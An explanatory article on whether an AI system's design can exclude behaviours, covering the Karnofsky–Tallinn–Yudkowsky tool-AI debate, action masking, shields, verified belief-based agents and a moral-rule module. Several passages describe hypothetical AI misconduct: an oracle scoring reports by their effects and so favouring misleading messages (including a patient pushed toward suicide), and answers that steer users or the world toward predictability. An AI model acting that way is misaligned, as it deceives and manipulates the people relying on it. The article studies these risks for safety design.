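# Can an AI system's decision loop guarantee that it will never take certain actions?

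## The argument from what the decision loop leaves out

Many AI systems make decisions by repeating a short cycle, called a *decision loop*. The system takes in data about its situation, predicts the results of each available action, scores those results, selects an action, and then either carries it out or reports it to a person. Phone route planners and chess programs both work this way. A system that carries out the selected actions itself is an *agent*.

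Some designers argue that the decision loop itself guarantees safety. If its steps only predict, score and report, they say, the system will not lie, acquire resources or act on its own, because no step does any of those things. This is the *exclusion argument*. Two recent proposals are related to it, Yann LeCun's planner with safety terms and Yoshua Bengio's predictor that never chooses, but the argument is easiest to examine in a 2011 email exchange in which one correspondent wrote out the whole loop as a program.

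Much depends on what the loop's steps consist of, and in most current systems some of them are neural networks. A neural network is a long formula containing many adjustable numbers, its *weights*. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Engineers set the weights through *training* rather than by hand. They run the network on examples, measure its error with a *loss function* L, and repeatedly shift every weight w slightly in the direction that lowers the error (w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size). Engineers choose the *architecture* themselves, which is the system's parts and the way they connect.

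The travel-time predictor in Google Maps shows that networks with the same diagram can compute different things. In *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps*, Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues (2021) describe a network that takes in a chain of about twenty road segments, with current and past speeds on each, and returns a travel time. They trained it on vehicles' actual travel times, using a separate copy with the same diagram for each region of the world and for each of five starting times, from now to an hour ahead.

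### A program of eight lines

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was evaluating the work of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Its researchers worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that matches or surpasses people at intellectual tasks in general. Karnofsky discussed the institute's work by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer sympathetic to the institute, and they continued the argument by email for six weeks. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains the whole exchange.

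Karnofsky's opening thought was that a computer able to calculate how the world would look after each possible action could just report the calculation. Tallinn pictured such an *oracle*, a system that only answers questions, as something strong enough to improve itself that refrains because protective mechanisms hold it back. Karnofsky did not see what there was to hold back. He sent two lines of code, one to compute a prediction and one to print it, and five days later a fuller version. In slightly different notation it runs:

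```
1  score = build_score(request)
2  best, best_value = none, minus infinity
3  for each action in action_list:
4      outcome = predict(action, data)
5      value = score(outcome)
6      if value > best_value:
7          best, best_value = action, value
8  report(best)
```

Line 1 turns the user's request into an *objective*, a function that gives every outcome a number. Karnofsky assumed that this step would understand a request about as well as a person does. Line 2 clears the record of the best action. Line 3 starts a loop through the list of actions, which the program does not extend. Line 4 calls the *world model*, the component that predicts what will follow from an action. It uses a fixed set of data, and the program never gathers more. Line 5 scores the prediction, and lines 6 and 7 apply the decision rule, which keeps the action if it beats the best one so far. Line 8 displays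 the best action. Karnofsky was thinking of something like the route map in Google Maps, which breaks a plan into parts and lets the user add a constraint and try again. In mathematical notation, the program reports the action a in the list A for which U(f(a, D)) is highest, where D is the data, f the world model and U the objective.

Suppose a driver asks for a route to the airport and counts each euro of toll as two minutes of driving. Each route's score is then −(driving time in minutes + 2 × toll in euros).

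| Route | Predicted minutes | Toll (euros) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 34 | 6 | −46 |
| Ring road | 41 | 0 | −41 |
| Through town | 38 | 2 | −42 |

The program evaluates the motorway first, with a score of −46. The ring road scores higher and replaces it as the best option. The town route scores one point less than the ring road, so line 8 shows the ring road. If the world model had estimated 44 minutes for the ring road, the town route would have won without any change to the program.

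Nothing in these eight lines drives the car. Karnofsky saw no need for a special protective mechanism because he found no function in the program that could try to seize computing hardware, rewrite the program or build another AGI, though the program might *suggest* such things. He gave the point its best-known form in a 2012 essay, which a reader reposted in part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. In the essay, a "tool" and an "agent" are both instructed to calculate the action that would maximise some quantity. The agent is then instructed to execute that action, while the tool is instructed to summarise the calculation for the user. Since neither of the tool's instructions is to maximise anything in the world, he saw no reason to expect deception in the summary.

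He told Tallinn that the program would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. But his claim was about what the program would do on its own.

### The premises

For some behaviour B, the exclusion argument needs three premises:

- No step of the decision loop produces B.
- The running system does nothing except carry out those steps.
- The description of B is at the same level as the description of the steps, so that someone who reads a step can tell whether it produces B.

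If all the premises hold, the system will not do B. The argument is valid, so any dispute is over whether a given system meets them.

The condition about levels is the easiest to overlook. "Sends a command to the steering motor" is on the same level as the program, so one can read the lines and see that none of them sends such a command. No line mentions "causes a traffic jam on the ring road" either, but that is on a different level, and if line 8 shows the ring road to ten thousand drivers at once, there may well be a jam. Deceiving somebody is a relation between a message, the facts and what the reader comes to believe. No single line could contain that relation, so its absence from every line is weak evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, made this objection to Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that people decide whether a tool would do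 something by asking whether it *sounds* like showing someone a plan, and that an instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else is "just more English". A mathematical specification would have to mention the user, the user's beliefs and the rest of the world, and it sounds much less safe.

The premise that the system does nothing else can fail without any change to the eight lines. Tallinn's example was a "master" program, a trivial outer loop that keeps asking the oracle which data to send over the internet to reach some goal, such as minimising the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not drive anyone's car unless the owner connects the two, which he called neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. He also thought nearly all software worked as a tool. Yudkowsky answered that some software acts without asking. Computers reallocate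 their own memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

Google Maps, Karnofsky's own model case, has since moved in the same direction. In August 2026, *Now you can chat with Google Maps to order food, reserve hotels* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the application's chat feature could place orders and make reservations. In November, *Google Maps' chatbot can find appointments and call to book them* (Holt, 2026) reported that it could telephone businesses. These actions are far from a seizure of power, and a proof about the route planner's loop would still be correct, but it would not cover the product now called Google Maps.

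### Outputs, effects and reasoning

People who say that a system "will never" do something may mean any of three guarantees, and the exclusion argument supports them very unequally.

An *output exclusion* is a guarantee that the system never issues a certain command or message. The argument is strongest for this kind of guarantee, and for the eight-line program it amounts to a short proof. The variable `best` starts out empty, and only line 7 changes it, always to an item from `action_list`. Line 8 therefore reports an item from the list or nothing at all. The proof does not depend on which values `predict` returns. If `predict` used a badly trained network, or one with random weights, the driver would get a poor route, but still one of the three. The proof does assume that `predict` returns a value and cannot affect anything in another way, such as through an internet connection or access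 to the memory that holds `best`. It also assumes that the computer runs the code as written. Engineers can check these assumptions without understanding the network.

How useful the guarantee is depends on which actions are on the list. If the list contains only three routes, the program cannot send anyone a threatening letter. If it contains every possible text of a thousand words, the same proof still holds but rules out almost nothing.

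An *effect exclusion* guarantees that a certain result never comes about in the world through the system. The listing alone cannot guarantee this, since people read the report and act on it. Yudkowsky gives a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is certain and near, the patient gives up and dies by suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. For this to happen, the loop has to score the *report* by its results, and Karnofsky meant his loop to score only the action. Yudkowsky expected designers to move from scoring the action to scoring the report. Once an oracle had given a dozen answers that nobody could check, they would require its plans to be understandable, and the reader's mind would then be part of what the system optimises.

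Karnofsky's notation leaves the matter open. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed that `predict(action, data)` could mean either what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if this computation outputs the action. On the second reading, the prediction includes how readers respond to the report, so the loop will favour suggestions that work well *as messages*, including misleading ones. Line 4 doesn't specify which reading applies, and with a trained network the answer may depend on the data. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists other ways a system's answers can have effects. For instance, a system might give responses that lead users to ask easier questions, or that make the world simpler and so easier to predict.

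A *reasoning exclusion* is a guarantee that a certain kind of computation, such as planning to deceive, never takes place inside the system. The argument supports this kind of guarantee least. The eight lines contain no such planning, but line 4 calls a function whose contents are not in the listing, so reading the loop cannot show what that function computes. For example, a world model that accurately predicts a swindler's next letter must somehow work out what would fool the victim, so it computes a deception even if none ever reaches the output. A network might also search over future actions although its designers gave it no planner (*learned planning*).

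### Tallinn's worry and Yudkowsky's four gaps

When Karnofsky sent the full program, he asked which of its functions Tallinn would be concerned about. A week later, Tallinn answered that it was "definitely" the prediction function. He had already proposed a test for designers of safe-looking oracles, in which they would ask the system something extremely hard, such as whether P equals NP (a famous open problem about which questions computers can answer quickly), and explain what guarantees that its effort to find the answer has no harmful side effects. In June, he objected more sharply that the two had agreed to define the system as a full AGI, so all the intelligence had to be somewhere in it, and the prediction function had become "a rug" with every potential problem swept under it.

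Karnofsky replied that a computer comparing several courses of action must be able to estimate what an action would lead to without performing it, as people do all the time. He pictured `predict` as a mathematical formula, modelled on human prediction and run on better hardware, that takes a digital description of an action and some data and returns a forecast. Computers evaluate complicated formulas every day, and he could not see how evaluating this one would interfere with the world.

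This reply is a sound defence of output exclusion. It also answers Tallinn's test, at least for a function that runs for a fixed number of steps, because such a function returns a bad estimate and stops when the question is too hard. But the reply does not address what the formula computes along the way, or whether its forecasts are honest. Karnofsky was confident on those points because he assumed that people would have understood human prediction well enough to write it down. The two never resolved their disagreement. Tallinn put the probability at less than 10 per cent, and probably less than 1 per cent, that the first AGI would be a system of this kind, free of side effects, and that nobody would use it to build a different kind of AGI. Karnofsky thought that such systems made up most of the ways in which AGI could arrive.

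Yudkowsky counted four "magical" components in the program, his term for parts whose workings nobody has yet explained. They are the component that grasps what the user wants, the world model, the component that explains the result to the user, and the planner that picks an action without trying them all. Karnofsky's code has no such planner because line 3 tries every action, which no real planner can do. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a paper by Google researchers, supports Yudkowsky on the model case, Google Maps. It treats listing every valid route between two points as intractable on a road network with hundreds of millions of nodes and edges.

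Planners instead search selectively. Yudkowsky's example was A*, a standard textbook method. It extends partial routes one junction at a time, always from the junction n with the lowest value of g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the cost of getting to n and h(n) is an estimate of the cost from there to the destination. If h never overestimates, the first complete route that A* selects has the lowest possible cost. When A* is too slow, programmers use weighted A*, which ranks junctions by g(n) + w·h(n) with w greater than 1. It usually finishes sooner, and the route it returns has a cost at most w times the lowest possible.

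In the airport example, the ring road has the lowest total, at 41. With w = 1.1, the planner may return any route with a total up to 45.1, so it could return the town route at 42 but never the motorway at 46. The driver could therefore get a different answer because of how the search went, even though every prediction is correct and the objective has not changed. Rubik's Cube is a larger example. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, but Yudkowsky noted that it took some thirty years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any position in at most twenty moves. He concluded that for general problems, the answer will depend on both the objective and which solutions the algorithm can easily produce.

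Output exclusion still holds, because a selective search also returns a member of its set. But the premise that no step produces the behaviour is harder to support, because the program doesn't specify the step that decides which candidates are scored, so we can't inspect it.

### Written by people or learned from data

Karnofsky's side of the exchange drew on how he expected people to build such programs. He granted that a program could learn superhuman chess by trial and error, because programmers know the rules and can simulate the game. But he thought a program could learn general intelligence that way only with a perfect simulation of the whole world. Even in chess, he pointed out, people had written the winning algorithms, and the hardware just ran them faster. He thought the great majority of useful superhuman programs were closer to "written by humans" than to written by themselves.

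He was right about chess as it stood in 2011. Six years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned its own way of evaluating positions by playing against itself. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then the strongest chess program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

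General-purpose systems were developed in the same way, but without needing the perfect simulation. Developers train them on enormous amounts of data with a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what they can do.

Google Maps also changed, and now uses trained networks to predict travel times and do much of the scoring. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes a 360-million-parameter model that Google trained on the routes people actually take. In Nottingham, the older system had sent drivers on a detour around a road with a large gate. Drivers kept using the road because the gate was almost never closed, and the new model gave that stretch a high score without any programmer writing a rule about the gate. An ordinary search algorithm still picks the route, so the loop is much as Karnofsky described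 it, but with learned functions where he expected hand-written ones.

Karnofsky (2016) also changed his mind, writing in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he no longer saw the distinction between tools and agents as a likely reason for experts' lack of concern about AI risk. He gave his technical grounds in a longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he summarised in that post. Deep learning (training networks of many layers) and reinforcement learning (training by reward) seemed to make the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to get, and reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He did not abandon the tool approach, but he saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

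Arguments from design limits nevertheless remain in use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, and found a family of claims based on what a system cannot do. Some of these claims, such as that a system cannot send commands to industrial equipment or can run only approved tools, depend on controls around the model and are in effect output exclusions. Others, such as the claim that a system cannot start tasks without human instruction, are classed as "intrinsic" because they depend on properties of the model itself.

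## Explicit rules and action filters that can be proved correct

Engineers usually build the controls around a model from ordinary code, and the exclusion argument works best for such code. People can read it and can *formally verify* some of it, which means proving mathematically that it has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The simplest control is an *action filter*, which has no learned parts and blocks forbidden actions before the system carries them out.

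### Setting a probability to exactly zero

Many trained systems pick their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on a network. The network gives each action a score, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the sum over all actions, so action i has the probability

p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

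A power of e is always greater than zero, so every action with a finite score has some chance of being chosen. Training that keeps scores finite can therefore make a forbidden action very rare, but not impossible. Suppose a delivery robot is at a red light, and its network scores crossing at 2, waiting at 1 and turning back at 0. The robot crosses with probability 0.665. If more training lowers the score for crossing to −10, the robot still crosses about once in 82,000 decisions.

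*Action masking* can guarantee that an AI system never takes a certain action. Before the softmax step, the program replaces the forbidden action's score with minus infinity. Since e to that power is zero, softmax gives the action a probability of zero.

| Action | Score | Probability without mask | Probability with crossing masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 2 | 0.665 | 0 |
| Wait | 1 | 0.245 | 0.731 |
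| Turn back | 0 | 0.090 | 0.269 |

Waiting is still 2.718 times as likely as turning back, so the mask does not change how the network ranks the remaining actions. The masked action's zero probability, like the proof about Karnofsky's eight-line program, does not depend on the network's weights.

The proof holds only if at least one action remains unmasked. Programmers often use a large negative number, such as −1,000,000,000, in place of minus infinity. This works as long as some other action has an ordinary score. But if the mask covers all three actions, they all have the same score, and a standard softmax gives each a probability of one third. The robot then crosses at a red light in a third of cases.

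Masking gives an output exclusion, but it is hard to know which commands to mask. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. Forbidding the car to cross the edge is useless once it is going too fast to stop, so the filter has to intervene long before then, when nothing is wrong yet.

### Shields that look ahead

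Alshiekh and colleagues designed a filter, which they call a *shield*, for reinforcement learning (training by reward). Engineers compute the shield in advance from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment.

Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy, although nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The safety rule is in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. It reads roughly:

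- always (level > 0) and always (level < 100);
- always, if the valve has just switched, it keeps the new setting for three seconds.

Both are *safety* properties in the technical sense, meaning that any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "The tank eventually fills up" is not a safety property, because no finite number of steps can show that it is false.

The environment model is also short. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, a closed valve lets in nothing, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The model has no probabilities and no heater. It is an *abstraction*, and it only has to allow everything the real tank can do.

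Alshiekh and colleagues use the rule and the abstraction to build a game between two players. The environment picks each new observation, the system picks each action, and the system loses if the rule is ever violated. For the tank, the game has 602 states. They then find the *winning region*, the set of states from which the system can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The standard method starts with all the states that satisfy the rule. It deletes every state in which some move by the environment would leave the system with no action that keeps it in the set. Deleting these states may mean that others have to be deleted too, so the method repeats until there are none left to delete.

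Suppose the valve opens at 94 litres. In the worst case nothing flows out, and the level rises to 96, 98 and then 100 before the valve is allowed to close. The method works backwards, first deleting the state "98 litres, valve open for one more second", since two more litres would break the rule. It then deletes "96 litres, two more seconds", which can lead to the first deleted state, and then "94 litres, three more seconds" for the same reason. Opening the valve at 93 litres leads to 99 at worst, which is allowed, so the shield blocks opening above 93 litres. Similarly, closing the valve at 3 litres could leave the tank empty three seconds later, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

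While the system runs, the shield looks up the current game state g and the latest observation l, and allows the actions

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

where δ gives the next game state and W is the winning region. The main theorem then follows by induction. The system starts in W, every allowed action keeps it in W, and no state in W violates the rule. Every state in W also has at least one allowed action, so the shield never blocks everything. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that it blocks no more than it has to. For any blocked action, some environment that fits the abstraction would carry a risk of violation if the agent took it.

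The proof does not depend on how the agent learns. A shield can act before the agent chooses by giving it a list of safe actions, like a mask that changes with the situation. It can also act afterwards and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one, but then the agent may never learn to behave safely by itself. If training credits the unsafe choice with the reward for the safe replacement, choosing the unsafe action can even be part of the best policy. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that such a shield has to stay on after training. The guarantee covers only the shielded system, and without the shield the network might overflow the tank within minutes.

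### When the environment model is wrong

The theorem has an exception built into the game. Alshiekh and colleagues count a state as safe for the system if the rule still holds or if the environment has already done something the abstraction rules out. They merge all states of the second kind into one "paradise state", from which the system always wins. A violation can therefore occur only after the abstraction has turned out to be wrong. This exception is mathematically reasonable, since no filter can work correctly in every conceivable environment.

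In an actual tank, the paradise state would be undesirable. Suppose the water pressure rises and the valve lets in 3 litres a second. If the agent opened the valve at 93 litres, which the shield allows, the level would reach 102 litres three seconds later. Once the readings show the excess inflow, the game enters the paradise state, where every action counts as winning, so the shield no longer blocks anything. The theorem is still true, but a sensible engineer would add an alarm and an emergency procedure, which would need their own justification.

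For a water tank, engineers can measure the flow and add a margin. In many other environments, nobody knows the relevant facts in advance, so the model has to come from data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) model such environments as a *Markov decision process*, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. They don't know these probabilities, so they sample every action in every state many times and calculate an interval for each probability. The shield then assumes the worst values that the intervals allow.

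This shield uses a risk budget, which starts at 0.05 if the designers accept a 5 per cent probability of ever violating the rule. Suppose an action leads, in the worst case, to an icy road with probability 0.1, and even the best driving from there has a 0.3 probability of a crash. If the alternative outcome carries no risk, the action's risk is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the shield can allow it. If the probability of the icy road were 0.2, the risk would be 0.06, and the shield could not let the agent choose the action with certainty. It could still let the agent choose it with probability 0.5 and a riskless action otherwise. After each step, the shield sets a new budget for the state the agent has reached.

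Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any agent that complies with the shield stays within the accepted risk, provided that the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. The intervals contain the true values only with a chosen level of confidence, so the shield limits the probability of a violation with that confidence but does not guarantee that one will never happen.

The data also can't show that an outcome is impossible. If an outcome has not occurred in N tries, the upper end of the interval for its probability is 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N), where τ is the accepted chance of error. This bound shrinks as N grows but never reaches zero. For τ = 0.05, a hundred tries without a skid are compatible with a skid probability of up to 3.6 per cent, and ten thousand tries with up to 0.037 per cent. A common workaround is to assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability,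 so that enough samples can rule out an outcome that nobody has seen. However, the samples do not establish that this assumption is true.

The team compared their robust shields with shields that treat the estimated probabilities as exact, using two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pacman game. The shields that treat the estimates as exact often earned high rewards, but they often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met it, except in one Pacman version when there were too few samples, because the intervals were then so wide that no robust shield could satisfy the requirement. Each evaluation had only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, which is too few to detect rare violations, so most of the support for the robust shields comes from the theorem. All the samples also came from a simulator,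 and if a simulator differs from the place where the agent will work, more samples will only narrow the intervals around the wrong values.

### Agents with explicit beliefs and goals

A shield's operation does not depend on why the agent picks an action. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and their colleagues at the University of Liverpool verify the decision-maker itself, which they can do because its reasoning consists of rules written by people. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes systems with three layers: motors and sensors at the bottom, continuous control such as an autopilot in the middle, and a program that makes the important choices at the top.

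This program follows the *belief-desire-intention* model, whose terms are metaphors. Its beliefs are entries in a database, its desires are goals it has to reach, and its intentions are the goals it is currently working on. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. In one example, the goal is to eat, and the database records that there is money but no food. The program then goes to the shop, has a subsystem buy food, goes home, eats and adds the belief "eaten". It adds this belief because doing so is the last step of the plan, and no sensor confirms it.

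To verify such an agent, the group uses a *model checker*, a program that explores all possible executions of another program and tests a property in each. Their checker runs the agent's actual code. Whenever information could arrive from outside, the checker follows one branch in which it arrives and another in which it doesn't. This covers every combination of inputs the agent can receive, without a model of the world that produces them. If a branch violates the property, the checker reports the sequence of steps that led there.

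The method requires a change in what is proved. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a move from

always (not bad)

to

always B(not bad)

where B means "the agent believes". The first formula is about the world. The second is about a database. Fisher and colleagues also give a rule for choices: if the agent believes that achieving some goal will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend that goal. An agent that passes this check never knowingly chooses an unsafe option, though it may choose one unknowingly.

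They argue that this is the right thing to prove because no model of the real world is perfect, so nobody can be certain what an action will lead to. We also judge people similarly, and consider a pilot safe if she uses the information she has to competently pick the safest option. Safety analyses of aircraft usually assume that the pilot means well, but engineers can check whether a program of this kind aims for the safest option.

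These programs represent intentions as explicit data, so the checker can prove that the agent never forms a certain intention. A mask or a shield cannot exclude reasoning in this way. But the proof covers only the reasoning in the agent's plans. A route planner or an image classifier that the agent calls could compute anything, and Fisher and colleagues say that they have not considered planning and learning in any detail.

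### An unmanned aircraft and its 500 feet

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) applies the method to a simulated unmanned aircraft. An agent called the Executive decides when to taxi, take off, change route or avoid another aircraft. It gets information from subsystems, including a detect-and-avoid sensor, and relies on a flight control system to fly the aircraft.

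One of the British Rules of the Air requires two aircraft that approach each other head-on to turn right. The team translated it as:

always (B(intruder aircraft) → eventually B(flight phase is emergency-avoid))

The model checker proved that the Executive satisfies this formula. The formula is an implication from one belief to another, and it does not cover whether the aircraft actually turns right. The team assumes that the sensor detects the intruder, the route planner calculates a path to the right and the flight control system follows it. They use the same formula for two further rules, one requiring the commander to take all possible measures against a collision and one forbidding flight so close to other aircraft that it creates a danger. The three rules demand different things of the aircraft, but for each of them the Executive only switches to the avoidance phase.

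"Eventually" also has no deadline, so an agent that switched phase ten minutes after the collision would satisfy the formula. An agent with a dead sensor would satisfy it too, because it would never believe there was an intruder and the condition would never apply.

To check the rule that aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from any other craft, Webster and colleagues added positions, speeds and headings to the checker's environment. The environment makes the Executive believe the separation is unsafe if the distance falls below 500 feet, and they verified that the Executive never holds this belief. In their scenario, a single intruder approaches head-on at the same altitude and does not change course. They checked sensor ranges from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the property held for all of them.

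Then the team compared the checker's environment with a more detailed flight simulator. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the smallest distance between the two aircraft was 1,129 feet in the checked model and 820 feet in the simulator. In the checked model, the aircraft changed heading instantly. After the team gave the model the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees a second, the smallest distance fell to 929 feet, 109 feet more than in the simulator. When they ran the check again, the 500-foot property still held.

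The margin was large enough here. But if the rule had required 1,000 feet, the aircraft with the 20,000-foot sensor would have passed the check in the first model and broken the rule in the simulator. The model checker couldn't have revealed this, even though it examined every step, because aircraft turn instantly in the model it checked. The simulator, too, only approximates real flight.

Adding such detail can leave some cases unchecked. If a sensor reports only "intruder" or "no intruder", the checker can try both values at every point. A realistic environment lets it check properties stated in feet and seconds, but may never produce certain inputs. If no simulated aircraft ever approaches head-on, the checker will not examine the code for that case. Webster and colleagues suggest using several environments with different levels of detail.

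The exhaustive search found a mistake that simulated flights had missed. The Executive received a fuel reading at three points in its mission but deleted the old reading at only two of them. It could therefore hold two beliefs about its fuel level, one out of date, and approve a route for which it had too little fuel. In the simulator, the aircraft had always carried enough fuel for this not to matter. The checker reported the fault in less than six minutes. Verifying the corrected program took almost two hours, although it had only 365 distinct states.

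### From beliefs to the world

A proof about beliefs can become part of a proof about the world, but it needs something on either side of it. For the aircraft, the whole argument would be:

1. If another aircraft is on a collision course, the agent comes to believe it in time.
2. If the agent believes it, the agent orders an avoidance manoeuvre in time.
3. If the agent orders the manoeuvre in time, the aircraft do not collide.

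Model checking can establish the second statement if the property includes a deadline. The first statement is about sensors and the third is about aerodynamics, and the evidence for both usually comes from tests. Suppose the sensor misses at most 1 in 100 dangerous encounters and the manoeuvre fails in at most 1 in 1,000. Together with the proof, these figures show only that at most 1.1 per cent of dangerous encounters end in a collision. The proof removes one source of failure, but the sensor still accounts for most of that 1.1 per cent limit.

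Fisher and colleagues make the same point with a rescue robot that searches a building after an earthquake. They proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found a person or that the area is empty. Its sensors may miss a survivor under the rubble, and the robot will then leave that person behind without violating the property. If we also assume that the sensors detect people accurately, it follows that the robot finds the person or that the area really is empty.

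Proving that an agent never believes something bad is happening is weaker than proving that it always believes nothing bad is happening. Dennis and colleagues explain "always B(not bad)", which is the stronger statement, as if it were the weaker one. An agent with an empty database satisfies only the weaker statement, because it has no belief either way. The 500-foot property is also of the weaker kind, since it requires only that the belief "separation unsafe" never appear. The checker's environment supplied that belief correctly. In a real aircraft, a broken sensor would make the property easier to satisfy, because the belief might not appear even when separation was unsafe.

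Even without sensor errors, rules can be hard to formalise and can conflict with each other. The Rules of the Air Regulations are about 15,000 words long, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) says that formalising all of them is not practically feasible, partly because some passages are ambiguous. Webster and colleagues formalised a selection and added requirements from interviews with experts, because good pilots do things that no regulation mentions and sometimes have to break a rule to stay safe. Two of the rules that Fisher and colleagues translated can conflict. One has the aircraft turn right when something approaches head-on, and the other forbids right turns during navigation near an aerodrome unless the pilot has been told otherwise. If an object approaches during such a navigational turn, no program can satisfy both formulas unless it first drops the belief that it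 is making one. Writing the rules in logic at least makes such conflicts visible.

### When a neural network supplies the facts

In the water tank, the shield gets the water level from a gauge. Many robots instead use a camera and a neural network that turns each image into a statement such as "two metres left of the centre line". The shield then permits whatever is safe in the situation that the network reports. If the report is wrong, the shield may permit an unsafe action, even though the proof about the shield is still correct. An agent whose beliefs come from such a network has the same problem. Logic can define "closer than 500 feet", but nobody has a formula for which combinations of pixels show an aircraft, and verifying the network is a separate problem.

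One response is to have the network return a set of possible states instead of a single state, as in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025). The designers use images whose true state they know to adjust the size of the sets, so that a set contains the true state with a probability they choose, say 99 per cent. The shield then uses the whole set. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), which compares this method with another on an aircraft-taxiing task, the shield blocks every action that would be unsafe in any state in the set.

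This guarantee covers only a single step, and only if new images resemble the ones used for the adjustment. Over many steps, an error becomes more likely. If each set has a 99 per cent chance of containing the true state and the errors are independent, the chance that a hundred sets all contain it is about 37 per cent. A miss does not always cause an accident, because the chosen action may still be safe. The 2025 paper therefore measures the safety of the whole system separately, with a model checker.

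The method in the 2026 paper keeps the network's single best guess and estimates how often the network outputs each state when another is true. As in the work of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, it puts intervals around these frequencies to account for the limited number of samples. Both methods sensibly treat the network as a measuring instrument with a known error rate, but that rate comes from data, and a different runway or an unusual sunset could change it.

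### A separate module for moral rules

A current proposal applies this division of labour to ethics. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, object that most AI systems mix together two questions, what would achieve the goal and what is permissible. If one network answers both, nobody can inspect or correct the second answer separately. Their architecture, GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt), has three modules:

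- The Moral Module applies explicit rules to the situation and lists the permissible *types* of action, such as "protect this information" or "report the risk".
- The Decision-Making Module, which may be a language model or any other agent, proposes a concrete action of a permissible type.
- The Guard checks the proposal and blocks it if it does not fit.

A person or committee called the Moral Advisor can object to what the system did and give a reason. The Moral Module then revises its rules.

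The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical therapy assistant. It starts with two rules, to protect private information and to follow the patient's explicit wishes, and the second has priority. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private information, so the first rule forbids the assistant from disclosing it. The assistant does nothing, and the Guard approves because no private information is disclosed. All three modules have worked correctly. The Moral Advisor then objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the Moral Module adds a rule requiring such reports, which overrides the privacy rule.

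Next, a patient writes the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule conflicts with the rule about wishes, and neither has priority. In this case, the hardest in the example, the Moral Module permits either course, so the choice falls to the Decision-Making Module, which the rules were supposed to constrain. The rules alone therefore do not guarantee an alert. The authors see this as a use for the flexibility of neural networks, which might estimate how serious the risk is. If the assistant does decide to report the risk, the Guard can reject a call to a number that does not belong to an emergency service.

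That last check is easy to program because the program only needs a list of emergency numbers. It is harder to check whether a paragraph of advice respects a patient's autonomy. Jahn and colleagues describe the Guard as "trying to ensure" that actions are permissible, and write that its check may be exact in some settings and "probabilistic at best" in others. In some cases the Guard would simply be a shield with moral rules. They consider hard guarantees for the Decision-Making Module difficult or impossible, but claim that explicit rules make formal verification and statistical guarantees easier to obtain, and that people can see which rule led to a decision and contest it.

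GRACE also needs facts before it can apply its rules, such as whether a location is private or harm is foreseeable. In a conversation, these facts have to come from text. GRACE allows neural components to interpret observations for the Guard, whose core remains symbolic. A mistake in that interpretation has the same effect as a false belief in the aircraft. GRACE has two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but the full system is still in development. Future work includes writing the action types in a temporal logic, generating the Guard from them automatically, and evaluating how reliably the whole system follows its rules.

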